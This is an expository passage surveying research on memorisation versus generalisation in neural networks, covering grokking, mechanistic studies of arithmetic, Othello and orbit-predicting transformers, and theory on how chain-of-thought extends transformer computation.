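2. It combines the angles for a and b using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the angle for a + b. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so there is no need to subtract 113.
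3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113. This equals 1, its highest value, when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results.

The last step is necessary because a single k barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. In the example, with k = 14, the right answer 27 scores 1 and the wrong answer 35 scores 0.998. If all five values of k count equally, 27 scores 5 and 35 scores about 1.4.

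Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing all the others improved them. The formula also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This is about as clear as evidence of a learned rule gets. However, the network was tiny and did only one task, so the result shows that gradient descent can produce a rule, but not whether it usually does so in a language model. There is also more than one possible rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums.

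Because the researchers knew the rule, they could track how it developed. At each stage of training they removed the five frequencies from the output to measure how much the network still got right from memory, then kept only those frequencies to measure how well the rule worked alone. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised. From then until epoch 9,400 it built the rule and relied on it more and more for the training sums, although neither accuracy curve changed. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the memorised part shrank, and only then did test accuracy jump. A sudden improvement in a score can therefore follow a long, gradual change inside the network, so such jumps are poor evidence in the dispute over whether abilities develop smoothly.

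### Why the rule replaces the stored answers

The network had more than enough space to store its training answers, so Ngo's mechanism can't account for this case. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits to store, so the roughly 3,800 answers need about 26,000 bits. The network's dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters. Even at Song and Ye's low rate of 0.785 bits per parameter, it could have stored nearly seven times as many bits as the answers need.

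Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by cost. Training of this kind includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so that gradient descent reduces

prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squares of all parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. After the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its prediction error by giving those answers higher probabilities, which normally takes larger parameters. The penalty pushes the other way. If the network contains both a store and a rule, training strengthens whichever gives more confident answers for the same total size of parameters. A store has to grow with every new example, whereas the rule already covers it. Above some critical number of examples the rule is therefore cheaper. The delay occurs because the store is quicker to learn.

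To test whether memorising more data requires larger parameters, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. These networks needed larger parameters as the data grew, while networks that used the rule did not. The theory also predicted two effects that they had not seen reported before. The first was that a network could lose a rule it had learned. They trained networks on the full table until the networks generalised, then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from perfect to almost zero, and this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. The second effect was that a network trained on close to this number of examples might partly use the rule and partly memorise. Out of 200 runs, at least six ended this way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

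Successfully predicting new effects is better evidence for an account than explaining known ones afterwards, but this account is incomplete because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours more efficient solutions, but they don't test this.

Song and Ye showed that the speed of memorisation also matters. They trained small networks on division modulo a prime and separately measured how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Memorising took about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the fraction of a network's capacity that the data would fill. It took about 37 epochs if the data would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 if they would fill half. Small networks memorised so slowly that they found the rule first and generalised without delay, even when they had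 room for all the answers. Larger networks memorised sooner and generalised only after a delay.

Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that for primes above about 168, which give larger tables, no size of network would consistently show grokking. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed it in all ten runs. Memorising first thus depends on the combination of network and data, and is not a stage every network must pass through. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had earlier produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic.

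### Does this happen in large language models?

A language model in pretraining sees most passages once or a few times, while Nanda's network saw each sum thousands of times. A large model usually has no long period in which it has learned its training data perfectly but fails on everything else, so grokking in its original form could hardly occur across the whole model. Varma and colleagues expected a more gradual change for another reason. Grokking needs one mechanism that is efficient but slow to learn and another that is inefficient but quick to learn, with nothing in between. Predicting text involves spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the many mechanisms involved probably differ widely in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned.

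Later studies report something like grokking in parts of the training data. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that models moved from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data. In June 2026, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* criticised earlier evidence from large models. Earlier researchers had tested the models only after further training, which could itself have produced the effect, and had identified grokking from the training error without separate test data. The newer study tested grammar during ordinary pretraining, using pairs of similar sentences of which only one is grammatical, and found a delay resembling grokking. Grammar is a modest example, and a delay in the scores doesn't reveal the mechanism. No one has yet followed a rule forming inside a large language model in as much detail as Nanda and colleagues did for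 addition.

### Removing what a model has memorised

Researchers can also test how much a language model depends on stored material by removing that material and seeing what still works. Merullo and colleagues did this with OLMo-2, an open model whose training data are public. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the prediction error rises when the parameters change in a given direction. A memorised passage is sensitive to changes in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage. When the researchers averaged curvature over about 20 million tokens, it was high in the directions that matter for many texts and close to flat in those that matter for only a few. They then deleted the flattest directions from parts of three of the model's 32 layers.

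They first tried the idea on an image network they had trained with 10% random labels. Before the edit, the network gave the false label for 82% of the mislabelled pictures and the true one for 11%. Afterwards, it gave the false label for 4% and the true one for 67%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67% to 72%. The network had learned a general way to classify the mislabelled pictures, but the memorised labels had been overriding it.

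In the 7-billion-parameter language model, the effect depended strongly on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The model lost nearly all its verbatim recall but still reasoned about as well as before on these tests. This is strong evidence against the view that recitation underlies everything a language model does. The edit also did some general damage, raising the model's average prediction loss on ordinary text from about 4.25 to 4.5 bits per token. A model of this size doesn't reason very well, so the result may not carry over to harder problems.

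Editing the model made its arithmetic worse. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model set out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised sums, or it may have had a precise method of calculation that little else in its training used. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that either would look flat on average, so telling them apart requires looking directly at how models do arithmetic.

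The model's accuracy on the heads of companies, which were among the rarest facts tested, fell by 78%, but its accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. Facts that appear often may come to rely on parts of the network that many other tasks use. If so, the network has no clean boundary between the parts that store facts and the parts that do general processing.

Attempts to locate recall and reasoning in different parts of a model face a similar difficulty. According to the review of earlier work in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), facts sit mainly in the lower and middle layers, and multi-step reasoning depends on the upper ones. But when Merullo and colleagues edited upper layers (23 to 25 of 32), the edit damaged factual recall much more than logic. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's internal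 activity can separate questions that need reasoning from those that need recall. It examines whether that direction stays the same after further training, which studies of a model at one moment cannot show.

Engineers can also build the separation in from the start. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a design that keeps the main language model fixed and puts new facts in an external store, so they take effect without retraining. However, the fixed model still contains all the facts it learned in pretraining. Merullo and colleagues raise the possibility that a model trained specifically for reasoning could be smaller. The difference in size would indicate how much of a present model is used for storage.

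## What trained networks compute inside

Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether their edit had removed memorised sums or a precise method of calculation. Researchers can investigate such questions by recording the activity of individual parts of a network, then changing that activity to see how the output changes. They have learned most from arithmetic, board games and planetary orbits, where they can compare what the network does with known rules.

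A network could have both heuristics and a world model, though people often discuss them as alternatives. A world model is something a network represents, and a heuristic is a way of working something out, so a network could assemble an accurate world model from hundreds of crude rules, and at least one network seems to do so.

### Three accounts of addition

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. To find which parts of a model affect the answer, they ran it on one problem, replaced the activity of a single part with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much probability shifted from 158 to 38. They then did the same for individual neurons, the network's smallest units, which each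 output a single number.

In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to answer arithmetic problems correctly. Most of these neurons applied a simple heuristic. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Many neurons each raise the correct answer's score slightly, and together they raise it above that of any other number, so no single neuron has to identify the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

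Of the important neurons, 91% could be assigned to at least one type of heuristic. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally lowered accuracy on other problems by less. On average, more of these neurons were relevant to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not explain its mistakes. However, the neurons gave the correct number less total support on the problems it got wrong.

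Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and described the computation very differently. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a straight line and on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, a model adds their turns, much as the small network for sums modulo 113 does. For 36 + 59, the dials work like this:

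| Numbers per turn | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Sum of the turns | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1, the same as 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 1 1/2, the same as 1/2 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the slowest dial, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The faster dials keep neighbours well apart. Even if the network could read the slowest dial exactly, it would not be quite enough, because 95 and 195 fall at the same point on it. The straight line separates them.

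To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the internal representation of a number in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with the values their formula gave. The replacement had up to 86% of the effect of the real activity. They could not isolate the step that combines the turns of the two numbers into the turn of their sum, and they accept that the dials may be only one of several methods a model uses.

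Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path makes a rough estimate, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other finds the exact last digit by using a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1, although they had found no sign of that method inside it.

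These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is a heuristic, but a network would also need it to read the ten-number dial. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could help the network read the straight line or the slowest dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of the important neurons in GPT-J rises and falls with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and that formulas based on these periods achieved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues agree that periodic features matter, but think they are only part of the mechanism. Haiku's two paths fit either account.

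The main disagreement is over how networks combine the turns, a step that nobody has isolated. A network may use trigonometric identities, in which case it has one procedure for every pair of numbers. Or thousands of neurons may each handle some of the possible pairs, which would make the result an approximation that could fail in unexpected places. The error rates give some support to the second possibility, at least for weaker models. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got only 80.5% right and Llama 3.1 got 98.0%. But a noisy version of a single procedure could also make mistakes, so the error rates don't settle the question.

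On either account, the models do something between memorising sums and following an exact method. A table of all those sums would have 10,000 entries, while Haiku's exact path needs only the 100 sums of one-digit numbers. Haiku also uses these stored entries outside explicit addition problems. Its entry for 6 + 9 is active when it continues a table of astronomical measurements, and when it predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number equals the number of years since 1959, so the correct year is 1995. When researchers replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

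This entry is a shallow pattern, yet the model uses it in texts that never mention addition. Another part of the network must first detect that a citation requires addition and identify which numbers to add. The researchers who traced these paths left that part, arguably the harder one, for future work.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved copies of one model, Pythia, from different stages of its training. The heuristics built up gradually from the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and they found no sign that a different mechanism had come first. No general rule later replaced the heuristics, unlike in grokking.

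### A network that tracks an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data included neither the rules nor any picture of the board.

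The researchers trained a small separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and it was usually right. They then altered the activity to represent a different board, and the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This second result is stronger evidence because it shows that the network uses the board information, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Later work found that the network marks each occupied square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, which suits the task because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board features.

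Othello-GPT therefore has a world model, but seems to compute it with a bag of heuristics. Researchers found many independent rules in the network, each for a small area of the board. For example, if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 already hold discs, one neuron marks nearby squares in that row as belonging to that player. The same rule would be valid anywhere on the board, but this neuron applies it only there. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains one compact method, though they thought it unlikely.

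This is a small example of the weak claim about language models, that they store separately what a better learner would infer once. However, the network's design may make this hard to avoid. A person can apply one rule to each line of discs in turn, whereas a network with eight layers has to check all the lines within eight steps. Many local rules working in parallel may be close to the best solution under that limit.

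In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 examples. A network that uses the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. A copy that had never been trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

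Training on Othello had made the network worse at telling boards apart. It most often confused boards that allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, the result often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right legal moves. The network had learned as much of the board as its original task required. Even this partial learning helped on a new task, judging which colour had more discs. The transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the copy without Othello training.

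### Chess without search

Strong chess programs usually search through thousands or millions of possible continuations before they move. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play without such a search. They used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to estimate the value of every legal move in each position from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. The network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs was only about 2300.

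Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, and most games soon reach one that nobody has played before, so the network can't have stored its answers. It learned from examples that Stockfish had produced by searching, and came to approximate the results of that search in a single pass. This was possible because Stockfish could supply reliable evaluations for billions of positions. The result supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that shallow patterns can be very powerful in some domains, but it is little evidence about problems for which no comparable source of training examples exists.

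A network may also look ahead internally. The network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero can choose a move without an outside search. Researchers studied it on puzzles where the first move works only because of a later one. Activity linked to the square of the player's following move affected the network's choice of the current move, and a probe could predict that following move with 92% accuracy. The network may have a general ability to look ahead, or it may have stored many familiar combinations several moves long, each of which includes the later squares. Testing it on positions without familiar combinations would help to separate these explanations, and researchers have tested language models on unfamiliar positions.

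### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues based their best-known experiment on the history of astronomy. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force, using laws that also applied to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws.

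Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. In new solar systems, even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

The researchers then trained the network further on examples of the force acting on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn this. For the planets of our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the correct forces, and the network estimated the rest poorly. On a larger set of simulated systems, they looked for the law implied by the network's estimates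 using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

A much simpler program was given the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and based each estimate on the two most similar stored examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its output every time. This is nearest-example prediction with the right measure of similarity supplied, so the transformer probably failed because it did not organise its data around the right quantities.

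One possible objection is that the orbits contained too little information. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same factor, so its own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Nobody could work out the size of the force from such orbits alone. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection in advance by supplying two correct force values for each test system, after which only the distance still varied. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal the masses. The network's implied law was still wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance.

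Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the form of the data. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. Nothing in the tokens showed that interval 3,500 was next to 3,501, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from examples. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this geometry only roughly, with a circular orbit appearing in its representations as four blurred clouds. A network can't find a law that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately.

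They therefore trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with noise added so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but it read the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks that used 100 positions also made better predictions.

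Kepler's approach was therefore better than Newton's for the task the networks were trained on, so training did not favour Newton's. An ellipse is also a compact description of every orbit in the data, so the network's failure to find Newton's law is weaker evidence that it found only scattered heuristics. Liu and colleagues, however, regard fitting ellipses as close to memorisation and expect it to fail on systems unlike those in training, though they call this speculation.

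Their solution depended on human knowledge, since they chose two positions because Newton's equations need only two. All their solar systems also had the same gravitational strength, which made the problem easier. Their probes show that the force was present in the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would use Newtonian quantities in a new task.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, and had to fill in the other forces. The models were not told that the values were forces, and most of their results were poor. They had presumably read about Newton's law many times, so their failure was in recognising where it applied, not in discovering it. Five systems are too few to show much, and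 all three models are now old. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa stressed that the study was about whether models had "done it so far", not what AI could ever do.

### Concepts inside a language model

Ordinary text has no single correct rule to look for, but researchers can check whether a language model uses the same internal concept in different situations. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. In English, French and Chinese, the same features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can interpret, represented smallness and the idea of an opposite. Other features determined the language of the answer, and replacing them changed the language but not the meaning. Anthropic reports that larger models share more of this circuitry. The proportion of features shared between languages was more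 than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. This is what we would expect if Ngo's argument is right, because one concept has replaced several language-specific patterns.

Researchers described to Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked for the most useful follow-up question. The description activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested asking about appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. The model had gone beyond a shallow pattern by representing an unstated cause of the symptoms and using it to choose a question. In other medical cases, it seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some sounder than others.

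The language models whose circuits these studies traced all date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models may use the same mix of mechanisms, but these results can't establish that.

### Is a bag of heuristics enough?

One general theory based on findings like these is the heuristics hypothesis, from 2024. According to this hypothesis, everything a neural network does is a combination of simple local functions, or heuristics, learned from data, and networks generalise by combining them in new ways. Its proponent also suggested, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them may be all that AGI requires, but later preferred to say that such systems could transform the world whether or not they count as AGI.

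The proponent also acknowledged that any computation can be divided into simple functions if their number is unlimited, and Cunningham's theory has the same weakness. The hypothesis becomes testable if the heuristics have to form an explanation that people can understand, with perhaps a thousand to a million heuristics for each token the model produces. The existing evidence may also be biased, because researchers can recognise a simple heuristic much more easily than a complicated data structure.

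A related theory from 2026 describes language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits, which are small programs rather than stored answers. The number of layers limits how many steps each program can take, but programs can use one another's results. A model can hold far more programs than it has neurons because they overlap, an arrangement called superposition. On this theory, a quick classification of the problem determines which circuits a model uses. That would explain why models often try one strategy after another instead of using the details of a failure to design a better one.

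Critics pointed out that shallow circuits can be combined into almost any program, just as simple logic gates make up a computer. Shallow parts therefore limit the whole only if something restricts how many can work in sequence. The theory's author conceded that long chains of thought might remove that restriction.

Four researchers proposed the fractured entangled representation hypothesis in 2025, which concerns how well a network organises what it has learned. They studied small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as random mutations changed the networks that drew them. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, and the results looked almost identical. In the bred networks, changing one parameter could alter a single meaningful feature,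 such as how far the skull's mouth was open, whereas a similar change in the networks trained by gradient descent tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture.

The four researchers suspect that large models have the same flaw and that it makes them worse at generalising and learning new things, but they demonstrated the flaw only in tiny networks. The two groups of networks also differed in more than the learning method, because gradient descent was used to reproduce a finished picture, while the website's visitors had no fixed target.

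### Gradient descent and evolution

The Picbreeder comparison relates to an older question of why natural selection would produce a general learner if gradient descent tends to produce local rules. One proposed answer is that changes are selected on different scales. Natural selection keeps random mutations that help over a whole lifetime. If a mutation helps a little in thousands of situations, those benefits add up, which favours very general abilities such as the brain's own way of learning. Gradient descent computes how to adjust the network to improve its answer to each training example, then averages these adjustments. It may never make a change that is not the best one for any single example but would be valuable across all of them.

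This argument is weaker than it appears. Gradient descent averages its adjustments, so those that help with many examples add up, while those that help with only one have little effect. It also found a general rule for modular addition in a network that had room to memorise the answers. Natural selection mostly produces specialists. It produced only single-celled life for about the first two billion years, and human intelligence is a rare exception. A real difference may remain, because gradient descent takes small steps that each reduce the error, while a random mutation can occasionally make a larger jump.

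Another reply is that people rely on heuristics too. Experienced firefighters, for example, often recognise a familiar situation and act without comparing alternatives. The proponent of the evolutionary argument agreed that what people learn in their lifetimes looks rather like a fragmented bag of heuristics, and thought gradient descent was more like this learning than like evolution. If so, finding heuristics inside a network is not evidence that it can't be generally intelligent.

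But people seem to acquire their heuristics from far fewer examples than language models need. When a heuristic fails, they can also reason deliberately, keeping intermediate results in mind for many steps. A language model runs its layers once for each token, so reasoning that needs more steps than the model has layers must continue across more than one token.

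## How short steps are chained into long reasoning

A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers, 96 in the case of GPT-3. For each token, a layer computes a new list of numbers from the lists that the layer below produced for that token and the ones before it. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. The model can therefore take only a fixed number of steps in sequence, each using the result of the one before, before it produces the next token.

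Suppose five cups stand in a row and a prompt lists 1,000 instructions, each of which rearranges all five. A network has to work out where each cup ends up. Applying the instructions one at a time takes 1,000 steps in sequence. If the network had learned to merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, it would need only ten rounds, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 to one. But for any fixed number of layers, some lists are still too long.

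Writing down intermediate results removes the limit. If the model writes the new order of the cups after each instruction, it only has to apply one instruction to the latest order each time, which is easy. The written order becomes part of the input, and the next pass starts again from the bottom layer. After 1,000 written results, the computation is at least 1,000 steps deep.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers on this kind of problem, using a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects and lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Networks that learned to write the running result solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased the written results just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Networks trained to answer without writing anything did well on short lists but failed on long ones, and those with more layers handled longer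 lists before failing.

### What the theorems establish

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that can be solved in a fixed number of rounds of parallel computation. If it can write enough intermediate steps first, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* by studying how the number of written steps affects which problems a transformer can solve.

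The single-pass limit, which they had proved earlier, is a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of constant depth can solve it, where the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n (such as n² or n³). The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each may take any number of inputs. The full results are:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
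|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing outside L, the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Among others, every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup problem is in the third row. It is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Most complexity theorists think the two classes are different.

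The proof for the last two rows shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then retrieves the last symbol written there. Imitating t steps takes t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a transformer's run of t tokens in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

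These results are for idealised transformers, whose internal numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. The proof that written steps add power also assumes a simplified form of attention and a small change to the standard design. The limits on what a transformer can do hold without these two assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that polynomially many passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² passes would be 100 million.

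TC⁰ contains addition, multiplication and sorting, so the theorems do not explain why a model gets a long multiplication wrong in one pass. The model may have too few layers for numbers of that length, or it may never have learned a suitable method.

That second possibility is the main thing the theorems leave open. They show that some setting of the parameters would carry out the computation, but not that gradient descent finds it. A lookup table can also express any finite task. He and colleagues showed that training does find the step-by-step method for rearrangements when the examples include the steps, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for artificial tasks. Neither result shows whether a model trained on human text will work out which steps an unfamiliar problem needs.

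There is decent evidence that the written steps matter in actual language models. He et al. let open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reason about competition mathematics, then erased the reasoning before the models gave their answers. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. The sentence result makes sense because the reasoning was already finished and often stated the answer, so the model only had to find it. The experiment therefore shows that the answer came from the text, but not which parts had been needed to reach it.

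### Does one token carry too little?

One objection is that the written text is a very narrow channel. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), and usually far fewer because the context makes it predictable. On this view, a model's reasoning resembles a line of people who each hear what has been said so far, think for a second and add one word. General-purpose planning may require keeping a large, half-finished picture of a problem in mind, and it is hard to see how that picture could be passed along one word at a time.

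Unlike a person in the line, a transformer computing a new token draws on the internal activity at all earlier positions as well as on the words. Merrill and Sabharwal include this in their definition. In GPT-3, that activity consists of 96 lists of 12,288 numbers for each token, well over a million numbers in total. If the model computes something useful while processing an early word, it can use the result hundreds of words later without having written it down.

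The reply has a limit, because a layer can draw only on what lower layers computed, at its own position or earlier ones. A result from layer 40 can be used only from layer 41 upwards, and anything computed from it sits higher still. Once a chain of results reaches the top layer, it can return to the bottom only through a token. The model can therefore draw on a large store of internal activity, but it can extend a chain of reasoning without limit only by writing text. The bottleneck is real for long reasoning, but it restricts how much new information returns to the bottom at each step, not how much the model has available. A thousand tokens can still bring back up to 17,000 bits, much as people with narrow short-term memories use paper to work through long problems.

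### The arithmetic of mistakes

A long chain of reasoning is useful only if errors in its steps don't ruin the result. If each step is right with probability 0.99, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

Now suppose the model catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten. If e is the error rate per step, c the share of errors repaired and n the number of steps,

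P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9, one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 90%. The chain length with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693.

Making the network deeper helps much less than the repairs do. A network that did two of the old steps in each pass, still with 99% reliability per pass, would need 50 passes instead of 100 and would succeed 61% of the time. To match the repairs, it would have to do ten old steps in each pass without becoming less reliable. Checking therefore probably matters more than depth in determining whether shallow steps can do what deep ones can.

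When the checking happens also matters. If a model can test only the finished result, it needs about 23,000 attempts at the whole 1,000-step chain, on average, to get one right. If it can test every step and redo the wrong ones, it needs about 1,010 step attempts in total. Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case of this step-by-step checking.

The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that a model's checks are independent of its mistakes. If a model misunderstands a problem, it may make a mistake and then approve it for the same reason, so c is close to zero for those errors. A compiler or a test suite doesn't share the misunderstanding. Models also learn to check and backtrack during reinforcement learning, but how much this adds is a separate question. Repairs can also introduce new errors or undo correct work.

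### Three papers against chaining

*Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, is the best-known early study of how language models fail on problems with many steps, though it is now mostly of historical interest. They used multiplication, logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. They could draw each problem as a graph of small computations and count its steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Merrill and Sabharwal cite the general finding that GPT-4 did worse as the graph got deeper.

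Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further on these tasks. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Fragments of the computations it got right appeared more often in its training data than fragments of those it got wrong. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of computations they had seen, and argued mathematically that success must fall exponentially with length. That argument is essentially the formula above with c = 0. It fairly described models that wrote one line after another and rarely went back, but it need not hold for all transformers.

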